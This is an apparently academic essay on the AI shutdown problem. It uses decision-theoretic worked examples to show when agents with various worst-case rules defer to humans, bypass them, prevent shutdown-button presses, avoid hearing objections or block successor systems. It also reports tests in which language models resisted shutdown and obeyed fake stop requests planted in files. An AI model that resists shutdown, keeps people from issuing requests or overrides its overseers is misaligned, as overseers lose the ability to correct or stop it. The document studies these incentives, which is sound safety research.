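An agent with a set of priors will also wait for a perfectly rational human. Let u be the plan's true value. Acting at once gives u, switching off gives 0, and waiting gives the larger of the two. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative in every ambiguous state, so by monotonicity the agent considers it at least as good overall. The argument uses none of the axioms that distinguish maxmin expected utility from rival decision rules.

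Suppose the plan is worth 60 if it is good and −40 if it is bad, and the chance that it is good is between 0.4 and 0.8.

| Option | Cautious agent | Midpoint agent |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | 20 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 24 | 36 |
| Gain from waiting | 24 | 16 |

The cautious agent gains more because it uses the prior on which the plan is most likely to be bad, which is when a veto is most useful. It would therefore accept more delay or inconvenience to get the human's decision.

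Caution instead reduces the gain from waiting when an agent would otherwise switch itself off. Suppose the chance that the plan is good lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The cautious agent values acting at −20, switching off at 0 and waiting at 12, so it gains 12 from waiting. The midpoint agent values acting at 0 and waiting at 24, so it gains 24.

If the lowest chance of the plan being good is zero, the cautious agent is indifferent between waiting and switching itself off. A pure maximin agent is also indifferent whenever the plan might be bad, because both options have a worst outcome of 0. It won't bypass the human, but it has no reason to propose the plan either. Under maxmin expected utility, waiting is strictly best if every prior in the set gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

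Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off for expected-utility agents. In their simulations, the robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants. Making it more uncertain strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers its value to the human, and the loss grows with the number of plans the robot can choose from. Designers who widen a set of priors to make an agent defer should expect a similar loss.

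### When the human can be wrong

People are not perfectly rational, and sometimes a machine shouldn't defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which had better not offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also study a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

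σ² × S − |μ| × R,

where S is how strongly, on average, the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and R is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot therefore waits when it is unsure of the plan and her decisions track the plan's value, and may stop waiting as it becomes more confident.

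Now suppose that the chance of the plan being good is known to be 0.9, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. Waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 60 − 0.1 × e × 40 = 54 − 58e.

The robot should wait as long as the error rate e is below about 6.9%. If it knows only that e is between 0 and 10%, the midpoint agent values waiting at 51.1 and waits. The cautious agent assumes e is 10%, values waiting at 48.2, and acts at once. It would sacrifice up to 1.8 to bypass the human.

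The cautious agent was therefore more willing to defer when the plan was ambiguous and less willing when the human's judgement was. It is most likely to bypass people when it is confident in its plan and unsure of their judgement. When both are ambiguous, the effect of ambiguity about the plan can easily be the larger one. For example, if the chance that the plan is good is between 0.4 and 0.8 and the human's error rate is between 0 and 10%, the agent values waiting at 19.2 and acting at 0.

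Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest looking for robots whose behaviour is robust to a range of ways the human might act. Taking the minimum over the human's possible error rates is a natural way to do this, but here it stops the robot from deferring.

A contaminated set of priors can also favor either waiting or acting. Suppose the robot's best estimate is that the plan is certainly good, but it gives a weight of 10% to the worst state. Acting is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−40) = 50. Waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 0 = 54, because she would stop a bad plan. An expected-utility agent with the same best estimate would gain nothing by waiting, so the contaminated set gives the robot a reason to defer that it would otherwise lack. But if the worst state can also include a human who approves the bad plan, waiting has the same worst outcome as acting and is no longer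 better. The robot then acts at once if its best estimate includes any chance that the human would mistakenly stop the good plan.

### Learning what people want

A real assistant would have to estimate people's preferences from what they do. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add this step. In a signalling game, one player sends the other a message about something only the sender knows. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function, and then acts, does nothing or defers to her.

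If the human is perfectly rational and the robot is uncertain about her utility, deferring is always best. If she sometimes errs, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected benefit of her veto outweighs the expected harm of her mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated games in which each message contained 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, whereas three methods that tracked uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions, some of which were to defer.

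Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who cannot tell two options apart when their values are close. To decide whether to defer to her, the robot must then compare a set of possible payoffs from deferring with the single payoff from acting. They consider using either the lowest payoff in the set or the highest. Suppose deferring gives 8 or 12 and acting gives 10. A robot that uses the lowest payoff acts at once, and one that uses the highest defers, so the worst-case comparison again makes the robot less willing to defer.

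People can also look less reliable than they are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that if trainers force someone to choose between options she finds incomparable, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. To the robot, this looks like error. Letting people say they cannot choose would prevent the confusion. Such confusion matters especially for a cautious agent, because a few apparent reversals could raise the highest error rate it considers possible.

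Even a perfectly rational human may know less than the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has a program for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the program is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

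| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. The pair's average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy programs without asking and waits only with modern ones.

Caution about the version doesn't restore the incentive to wait. With a legacy program, acting gives 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Waiting gives 0 on version 1.0, because the user refuses for fear of a crash, and −1 on version 2.0. Acting is at least as good in both states, so monotonicity now favours bypassing her. A cautious assistant would differ from an ordinary one only if it thought the chance of version 1.0 might be below a quarter. It would then switch itself off rather than run the program.

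If the user knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by always waiting. But Garber and colleagues also show that telling the user more, without telling her everything, can make the assistant wait less often.

### Not wanting to know

Neth argues that some agents would not defer because they would not want to learn what people think. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. Under that theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. But an agent that gives special attention to worst cases does the same with the risk of misleading evidence, and may prefer to stay ignorant. Neth cites a 2009 paper by Al-Najjar and Weinstein on how this applies to ambiguity aversion. He adds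 that Good's theorem can fail even for expected-utility agents, because exact updating is computationally intractable and an agent may doubt that it will update correctly.

The argument is weak against the original game. If the human's decision takes effect automatically, the agent makes no later choice that the information could make worse, and monotonicity guarantees that waiting is at least as good. If the agent instead chooses what to do after hearing the human's answer, a perfectly reliable answer settles whether the plan is good under every prior the agent still has, so the agent does what the human would have done.

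There is one exception, which involves an agent that values each possible answer separately before averaging. Suppose its set of priors contains the following two and their mixtures:

- On the first prior, the plan has a 20% chance of being worth 100 and an 80% chance of being worth −10.
- On the second, it has a 90% chance of being worth 15 and a 10% chance of being worth −10.

Acting at once is worth 12, and waiting is worth 13.5 if the agent takes a single minimum over the whole game. But the plan might be worth only 15 after a "yes", and the chance of a "yes" might be only 20%. An agent that combines these two figures values waiting at 3, although neither prior contains both, so it bypasses a human who never makes mistakes. Enlarging the set of priors until it is rectangular solves this particular problem, because the same pessimistic combination then lowers the value of acting to −5,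 and the agent waits.

Neth's argument is much stronger when answers can mislead. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, but her answer might not reflect her preferences because she is lying, deceiving herself, or speaking over a bad line. If the chance of such an error is above about 1.2%, Rob does best to book without asking. In the first hotel example, where Rob was less confident, the threshold is about 31%. Neth notes that for any nonzero chance of error, a sufficiently confident Rob won't defer.

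This Rob is still willing to listen. Neth distinguishes deferring, which gives Alice the final decision, from listening, where Rob hears her answer and then decides himself. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, but listening is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says.

A cautious agent may also refuse to listen. For the plan with a 0.9 chance of being good, we can compare an expected-utility agent that is sure the human errs 10% of the time with a cautious agent that puts the error rate between 0 and 10%.

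| | Expected-utility agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 50 | 50 |
| Value of deferring | 48.2 | 48.2 |
| Value of listening and then deciding | 50 | 48.2 |
| What it does after a "no" | Goes ahead | Switches itself off |

After a "no", the expected-utility agent thinks the plan still has a 50% chance of being good. The plan is then worth 10, so the agent ignores the human. For the cautious agent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 50%, since the human may never make mistakes. On the least favourable prior the plan is worth −40, so the agent obeys. But before it hears the answer, its least favourable prior is the one on which the human errs most, and on that prior obeying is a mistake. Like the agent that planned to take the hill road and then took the railway, it expects to make a choice that it doesn't now want to make. It would give up as much as 1.8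 to avoid hearing the answer.

This agent is more obedient than the expected-utility agent once someone has told it to stop, but it also has a reason to keep people from telling it. With a shutdown button, for example, it will respond to a press but would rather prevent one.

Neth also objects that the game was supposed to free designers from having to specify an agent's goals correctly, but once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over people's preferences, which is presumably just as hard to specify. He is right about agents with a single prior, but a set of priors makes the task somewhat easier. Suppose the human errs exactly 5% of the time and the plan's chance of being good is between 0.9 and 0.99. An agent that uses the midpoint, 0.945, values acting at 54.5 and waiting at about 53.8, so it acts without asking her. The cautious agent uses 0.9, values acting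 at 50 and waiting at 51.1, and defers. Designers don't need to find the right prior, as long as the set includes one that gives the plan a low enough chance of being good. But they must also keep the agent's doubts about people within narrow limits, and nobody knows how to train an agent to doubt so selectively.

### Obeying a request

Thorstad questions how much Thornley's theorems show, on the grounds that requests carry information. His example is a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating to not eating, but it also prefers not eating if someone has asked it to stop. Thorstad argues that the First Theorem describes only the first kind of preference, while our ability to shut down a dangerous agent depends on the second.

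Thorstad therefore adds a step to Thornley's model in which a person may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. A request makes a press more likely. It is also evidence that something terrible may happen if the agent continues, and Thorstad expects many agents to prefer shutdown once they take this into account. They only need to believe that people tend to have good reasons for such requests, and need not be averse to manipulating the button.

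Caution can strengthen this effect. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to Robot if no patients are poisoned and −200 if they are, while shutdown is worth 20. A supervisor asks Robot to shut down, and Robot concludes that the chance of a poisoning if it continues is between 10% and 40%. An agent that uses the midpoint, 25%, values continuing at 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25 and stays on. A cautious agent uses 40%, values continuing at 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, and prefers shutdown.

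The First Theorem still applies after the request if a later press would tell Robot nothing new. The cautious Robot now prefers P to U, so it reliably chooses Cause. Thorstad doesn't mind this, and pressing the button does seem harmless when somebody has just asked for it. But his version of the shutdown problem also requires that agents not try to prevent requests. An agent could satisfy all his conditions on behaviour after a request and still try to stop people from making one, as the cautious agent did when it was unsure of their judgement.

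Thornley could also reply that a request is evidence of what people consider bad, which need not be bad by the agent's standards. Suppose Robot cares only about the number of boxes it delivers. It may correctly infer from the request that it is about to poison someone, but continuing is still worth 100 to it and shutdown 20. Worst-case reasoning can amplify a weak concern for patients, but it makes no difference if Robot has no such concern, because the minimum is over Robot's own utilities and a poisoning doesn't lower them.

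Thorstad anticipates a reply of this kind. He again answers that Thornley hasn't shown that agents will be this indifferent to human wishes. Thornley does argue that human preferences are too complex for a simple formula, and that engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train. Thorstad thinks these points make it likely that agents will sometimes do things we don't want, but not that they will cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

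But people need a shutdown button most when training has given an agent the wrong goals, and such an agent has the least reason to care about what a request reveals. The off-switch game avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the robot already aims only at the human's good.

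## Worst-case rules proposed for AI systems and where they place shutdown

Designers who cannot say exactly what is good for people might give an agent several candidate goals and have it serve all of them. The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed such a design for low-impact AI, which avoids making large changes to the world.

### A minimum over goals

Taylor's agent has many utility functions. Call the set of candidates G. To score a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), the agent works out the policy's expected value under every function in G and keeps the lowest:

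V(policy) = min over v in G of E[v | policy, O].

O stands for facts about our world that the designers program in. The agent follows the policy with the highest score.

The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so a minimum over several functions means little until somebody fixes their zeros. Taylor sets each function to 0 at the expected result of shutting down immediately. The agent then has a reason to act only if acting has a positive expected value under every function in G. For example, suppose Robot's designers can't decide whether it should care about deliveries or about keeping the medicine in the cold store fresh. A rushed plan that leaves the doors open is worth 80 for deliveries and −5 for freshness, and a careful plan is worth 40 and 2. Each plan's score is the lower of its two values, so Robot chooses the careful plan (2) over shutting down (0) and the rushed plan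 (−5).

The units are still arbitrary, and Taylor concedes that a goal that is much harder to advance than the others will take up more of the agent's resources. Without the facts in O, the agent might favour deliveries in our world and compensate by favouring freshness in another world it considers possible. Even with them, the agent can guarantee only that no goal loses out as far as O shows. If people know about a danger that O leaves out, the agent may not avoid it, and nobody can write down everything they know.

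The agent may also do nothing. If G contains a function and its negative, anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount, so no policy can score above 0. Taylor notes that such an agent at least makes nothing worse in expectation.

A less extreme disagreement between goals leaves room for learning. In Taylor's toy example, there are two candidate goals and three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value under first goal | Value under second goal |
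|---|---|---|
| Serve the first goal | 5 | 0 |
| Serve the second goal | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |

With no further evidence, the agent compromises and scores 3. If it will see a signal that points to the correct goal 75% of the time, serving the indicated goal has an expected value of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever goal is correct, so the agent prefers to follow the signal. It would do so for any signal that is right more than 60% of the time, and it doesn't need a prior probability for either goal. But the more the designers put into O, the less a later observation may add about which goal is correct.

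Taylor also sketches a version meant to respond to a shutdown signal. It adds the designers' best guess at the right goal, multiplied by a small weight, to the minimum over G. If the weight is 0.01 and the best guess can gain at most 100 over shutting down, no goal in G can lose more than 1 in expectation, because otherwise the agent would do better to shut down. If people are less likely to press the shutdown button when the best guess is right, the agent can pursue that guess less eagerly after they press it.

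Pressing the button makes Robot less eager but does not necessarily stop it. Suppose Robot's best guess is deliveries, and it has let the cold store get a little too warm while pursuing them. When somebody presses the button, deliveries matter less and freshness is the goal with the lowest value, so Robot may next go and repair the cold store. Taylor thinks this tendency to make up for earlier losses could be quite dangerous, and doubts that we could trust such a system to do these calculations instead of simply shutting down.

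One objection is that if G contains a mistaken function, people may notice and build a new AI without it, and the old agent seems to have a reason to stop them. Taylor replies that the zero point already includes whatever people would do after a shutdown, including building the new AI. The agent therefore won't act in a way that scores lower on the new AI's goal than shutting down would, as long as that goal is in G.

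This limits the damage, but the agent can still have an incentive to block its successor. Suppose blocking is worth −10 for deliveries and 4 for the mistaken function. On its own, blocking scores −10, the lower of the two values, so the agent rejects it. But suppose the agent can also make extra deliveries, worth 12 for deliveries and 0 for the mistaken function. Delivering without blocking scores 0, while doing both is worth 2 and 4 and so scores 2, which leads the agent to do both.

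### What the theorems imply for Taylor's agent

Taylor's rule is a form of maxmin expected utility in which the ambiguous state is which goal is right, and the set of priors contains every distribution over G. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on the goal with the lowest expected utility, which gives Taylor's formula.

Setting every function to 0 at shutdown makes shutdown a constant act, the case in which maxmin expected utility satisfies Better Chances for the button. If a press with probability p has the same effect as shutting down immediately, the agent values its situation at (1 − p)V(U). With the careful plan, Prevent is worth 1.8, Leave 1 and Cause 0.2, so Robot chooses Prevent.

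V(U) can't be negative, because the agent can always shut itself down and score 0. The agent therefore never strictly prefers a press, which rules out shutdown-seeking. But it strictly prefers to continue exactly when some plan benefits every goal in G, so whenever it has something useful to do, it also has a motive to prevent a press. Disagreement among the goals doesn't remove this motive, because taking the minimum still gives every option a number and so leaves no preferential gap.

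Designers could add to G a function that loses value whenever the agent interferes with its shutdown button. Prevent would then score below 0 however much the other goals gained, because a plan's score is the minimum across the functions in G. This addresses the worry that an aversion to interference might be too weak in an emergency. But the function would penalize only the kinds of interference it covered, so the designers would still need to define button manipulation.

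The zeros also apply only to an immediate shutdown. Suppose continuing is worth 8 for deliveries and 2 for freshness, while a press halfway through the night is worth 2 for deliveries and 8 for freshness. An even chance of a press gives 5 for both, so Robot favors that chance, as it did when the night crew's boat offset the hill road.

### When zero is the worst outcome

In Taylor's design, an action can be worse than shutdown. Many reinforcement learning agents can't represent this, because their rewards never fall below 0. One example is the agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it takes a minimum over models of how the world works.

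The agent ranks its models by how probable it thinks they are and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then works out each policy's lowest expected reward across these models and follows the policy for which that figure is highest. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with a β of 0.95 "95% pessimistic".

Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so it also has a mentor, perhaps a human, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its beliefs, and calculates the value of following the mentor under these models. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own pessimistic estimate by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability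 of deferring falls to zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as Robot cutting the cable to its shutdown button. Some world-model agrees with the true one until Robot cuts the cable and then predicts a reward of 0 forever, so no experience so far can count against it. If the agent keeps this model, cutting the cable has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent therefore does something else or, if nothing is worth more than 0, defers to the mentor.

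The probability that an action chosen by the agent, not the mentor, ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the initial probability of the model that predicts disaster. If w is 0.001, keeping this bound below 1% requires β to be above 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone at first can help, since both the true model and the disaster model gain probability as other models fail. If w rises to 0.05, a β of 0.9995 gives a bound of 1%.

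Cohen and Hutter define their agent without a separate value for being switched off. If being off means getting no more reward, it is worth 0, the same as the disaster, so the agent ranks shutdown joint last. But it probably won't cut the cable if nobody has ever done so. This is an advantage over training an agent to avoid manipulating the button, because the designers do not have to define the forbidden event.

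This protection has gaps. Under a prior that favours simple models, w tends to be lower for more elaborate tricks, so the bound is weakest for the tricks that designers are least likely to foresee. Precedent can also remove the protection. If the mentor once disconnected the button for cleaning, disconnecting it is no longer new, although disconnecting it without permission might be. An agent that has seen enough harmless disconnections has the usual reason to prevent the button from being pressed. Deferring to the mentor also differs from shutting down, because the mentor chooses an action and the agent keeps running.

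Cohen and Hutter add an informal argument about an agent that might seize control of its own rewards. To do this securely, it would have to keep people from taking control back, which might mean controlling all infrastructure. A pessimistic agent might believe that its reward is whatever number somebody types at a keyboard, or possibly how satisfied its operators are. Under the second model, seizing the keyboard is worth little, so the agent doesn't try it. Cohen and Hutter say this needs a more rigorous argument. Their agent also takes too much computation to run except with very simple models.

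*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also gives shutdown a value of 0, because the off action in the environments it considers leads to a reward of 0 forever. Another action lets the agent tamper with its rewards. The paper concludes that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises expected reward fully corrigible in all of these environments.

An agent may treat its own ignorance as shutdown. Martin and colleagues read the missing probability in AIXI's predictions as a chance of death, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reading it as total ignorance about what comes next is just as natural. Under the ignorance reading, the agent has a set of priors containing every way of assigning the missing probability.

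Suppose Robot predicts a night worth 10 with probability 0.6 and a night worth 4 with probability 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 missing. If the missing probability means shutdown, worth 0, the expected value is 7.2. If it means ignorance, taking the minimum means assigning it to the worst possible night, which gives 7.2 if that night is worth 0 but 5.2 if it is worth −20. Wyeth and Hutter show that the standard value formula for reward-maximising agents also fits the worst-case reading. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

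### Infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy, Alexander Appel and others have developed since 2020, is for agents whose models do not include the true world at all. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a first working version for simple problems. Its agent judges a policy with payoff f by the lowest value of

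λ × E[f] + b

over a set of evaluators. Each evaluator has its own probability distribution, a scale λ and an offset b. With λ at 1 and b at 0 throughout, this is maxmin expected utility.

The offset b matters once the agent learns something. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent adds the value it expected from that possibility to b instead of discarding it. In the earlier example, the Robot planned to take the hill road, with a boat going out if somebody pressed the button. There was an even chance of a press, and nobody has pressed. If an evaluator assigns probability r to the road being open, the offset is the value of the boat trip that didn't happen, 0.5 × 10 × (1 − r). The hill road adds 0.5 × 10 × r, for a total of 5 whatever r is. The railway instead adds 0.5 × 3, and its total is lowest when r is 0.8, at 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

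Robot therefore takes the hill road as planned instead of switching to the railway. Like the Robot that stuck to its initial plan, it still has a target for how often people press its button. If shutdown has a fixed value, the offset is the same for every evaluator, and Better Chances still holds for the button.

Aryal and colleagues tested the infra-Bayesian agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers that pay out at different rates. In one experiment, an unknown mechanism reset the odds before every pull. The first lever paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent always pulled the second, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have done so however well the first seemed to pay. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs a prior over the odds. With a uniform prior it would make the same choice, but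 some other priors favour the first lever.

Another experiment tested what happens when a prior is badly wrong. One lever paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky. Regret here is how much less an agent could expect to earn than one that knew which world it was in.

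| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case agent avoided most disasters without needing an accurate prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian agent, because it kept away from the better lever.

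None of the experiments included a way to turn the agent off. If we added an off action worth 0, it would rank below the safe lever, worth 0.3 a pull, and above the trapped one, worth −9.3 a pull if the trap goes off once in a hundred pulls. An agent that had learned which lever was safe would prefer to stay on, but an agent that had a single pull left and did not know which lever was safe would prefer to be off, since a random pull in a risky world is worth −4.5.

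### Tests on language models

Nobody programmed a particular decision rule into today's language models, so we have to infer what we can from their behavior. In the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, models could keep solving mathematics problems only by getting around a shutdown. Thorstad reports that Grok 4, the most persistent of them, still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, but only 2% of the time when told that this took priority over any other instruction.

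Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning to find out why the model resisted shutdown. It attributed the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that complying with shutdown came first. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the DeepMind team told models that a more capable system would replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general drive to survive.

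This explanation is reassuring about survival drives, but it fits the First Theorem well, because Robot blocks its button only to deliver boxes. A clear instruction seems to change which outcome the model prefers, and its effect is little evidence of how the model handles risk or ambiguity. In Schlatter's experiment, a model that understood its situation had to choose between being shut down and carrying on. Under expected utility, pure maximin and maxmin expected utility, an agent that prefers carrying on and is sure of succeeding should carry on.

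Newer tests have the same limitation. Biyani and colleagues classified the reasons models gave for not stopping, but warned that these labels do not establish a model's motivation. On the command-line tasks, models called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses and prioritized finishing the task in 22%. On the software-repair tasks, they gave no reason in about half. Kimi K3 treated a warning that its budget was nearly exhausted as a reason to finish quickly, even though the warning included an order to stop.

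Compliance is not always good behaviour either. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read, and gave them no way to check signatures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B, which often ignored genuine ones, stopped for none. The cautious agent that obeys a "no" but would give something up to avoid hearing it would also count as fully compliant.

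*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for ambiguity aversion by offering them a choice between a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning and one with unknown odds. It reports near-complete ambiguity aversion in models that reason before answering. When the odds were known, the small model studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, almost always chose the option with the higher expected value. Maxmin expected utility predicts this combination, but so do other ambiguity-averse rules. An expected-utility agent would also avoid the unknown gamble if it suspected the odds were stacked against it. The preference was not very stable, and weakened when a pattern associated with sadness was added to the model's internal activity.

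Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, is more careful about what such choices can show, and deliberately makes no claim about what a model computes internally. Helzner gave two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choices between Ellsberg-style urns and measured how closely they followed expected utility. The method can't test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the model at least approximately maximises expected utility and estimates only how reliably it does so.

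A shutdown test that could distinguish the rules would have to vary what the model knows about the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. As with Robot's new supervisor, an agent using maxmin expected utility would give up more to make a press impossible when its chance could be anywhere from 10% to 60% than when it is known to be 35%. An expected-utility agent that used the midpoint would give up the same amount in both cases. But an expected-utility agent that always assumed 60% when given the range would make the same choices as the maxmin agent, so the test would also need a case in which shutdown is better than continuing. In that case the maxmin agent would assume 10%, and would give up more to guarantee a press than an agent that still assumed 60%.

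## Related rules that break one of the conditions

Like a pure maximin agent, an agent falls under the Second Theorem if it gives each option a number that doesn't depend on the other options. It also falls under the Third if it is patient and satisfies Pareto Indifference. Replacing the minimum with some other summary of the priors doesn't change this.

Hurwicz's weighted average of the best and worst cases can be applied to a set of priors by averaging the highest and lowest expected utilities. In the hill road example, the expected value of continuing ranged from 4.4 to 7.6, and shutdown was worth 5. If w is the weight on the lowest expected utility, continuing is worth 7.6 − 3.2w, so Robot prefers to continue if w is below about 0.81 and to shut down if it is above. A chance of a fixed shutdown changes the highest and lowest figures in the same way, so Better Chances holds for the button.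 Robot reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers to continue and Cause if it prefers to shut down.

The smooth ambiguity model, which Alary and colleagues applied to insurance, is more interesting. The agent gives each prior π a weight μ(π) and values an option f by

V(f) = Σ μ(π) · φ(expected utility of f under π),

where φ is a function that rises more and more slowly. This makes the agent dislike variation between the priors. The Second and Third Theorems still apply, but Better Chances can fail even when shutdown has a fixed value, which never happens with maxmin expected utility.

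Suppose Robot gives two forecasts equal weight. Continuing is worth 2 on the first and 10 on the second, and shutdown is worth 4. Let φ(x) = −1/x. The last column gives the guaranteed utility that Robot finds as good as each option.

| Chance of a press | First forecast | Second forecast | Equivalent guaranteed utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 3.33 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 3.57 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 | 4.20 |
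| 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Robot prefers shutdown to continuing, so under Better Chances it would choose Cause, but it chooses Leave. A 50% chance of a press halves the gap between the forecasts but cuts the penalty for ambiguity by more than two-thirds, from 2.67 to 0.8. Unfortunately, this is the same kind of escape as in the example of the night crew's boat. Robot has a target for how often people press its button, which is about 69% here and changes whenever its prospects change.

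### Minimax regret

The regret of an option in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option available in that state. An agent that follows minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret across states is smallest. Since an option's regret depends on which other options are available, the rule violates Option Set Independence.

| Option | Road open | Road flooded | Largest regret without the boat | Largest regret with the boat |
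|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue by van | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Shut down | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Continue by boat | 0 | 9 | | 10 |

When no boat is available, Robot prefers the van to shutting down. When a boat is available, it prefers shutting down to the van, although it doesn't want the boat either. Thorstad cites a 1993 paper by the economist Amartya Sen as a challenge to the idea that a preference between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available, so the reversal may not be irrational.

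Minimax regret can also lead Robot to leave the button alone. If only the van is available and the press has its usual probabilities, the largest regrets are 2.4 for Prevent, 2 for Leave and 4 for Cause. Robot then chooses Leave, because a compromise between continuing and shutting down limits its regret in both kinds of weather. If Leave gave an 80% chance of a press, its largest regret would be 3.5 and Robot would choose Prevent. If shutdown were worth 0, Prevent would be the best action in both kinds of weather, and Robot would choose it with no regret.

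When the outcomes are certain, an option's regret is how far its utility falls below that of the best option. The agent therefore makes the same choices as an expected-utility agent in these cases, including in the fact-finding example.

### Requiring every prior to agree

An agent could instead leave two options unranked when the one with the higher expected utility depends on which prior it uses. Under the economist Truman Bewley's rule, the agent weakly prefers f to g only if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every prior in its set. If continuing is worth between 4.4 and 7.6, depending on the prior, and shutdown is worth 5, Robot has no preference between them. This is a preferential gap, because Robot would still have no preference if continuing were 0.1 better in every state.

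Maxmin expected utility is one way to fill gaps in an agent's preferences. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) considers an agent with two sets of preferences. A preference is objectively rational if the agent could convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others could not convince the agent that it is wrong. The objectively rational preferences can have gaps, but the subjectively rational ones must be complete because the agent eventually has to choose something.

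Two conditions connect the objective and subjective preferences. Consistency requires every objective preference to be a subjective preference too. Caution requires the agent to subjectively regard a constant option as at least as good as an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one is objectively at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, together with some more standard axioms, these conditions hold exactly when a single set of priors and a single utility function produce both sets of preferences, with the objective ones following Bewley's rule and the subjective ones following maxmin expected utility. Uncertainty aversion follows from Caution, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

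This explains why the cautious Robot chose Cause when shutdown was worth 5. Shutdown was the constant option, and not every prior favoured continuing, so Caution made Robot prefer shutdown. Gilboa and colleagues admit that Caution is a demanding assumption and consider dropping it. If the completed preferences satisfy full independence instead, the agent uses one prior from the set. With the midpoint prior, continuing is worth 6 and Robot chooses Prevent. Both ways of completing the preferences give Robot a reason to interfere with its button.

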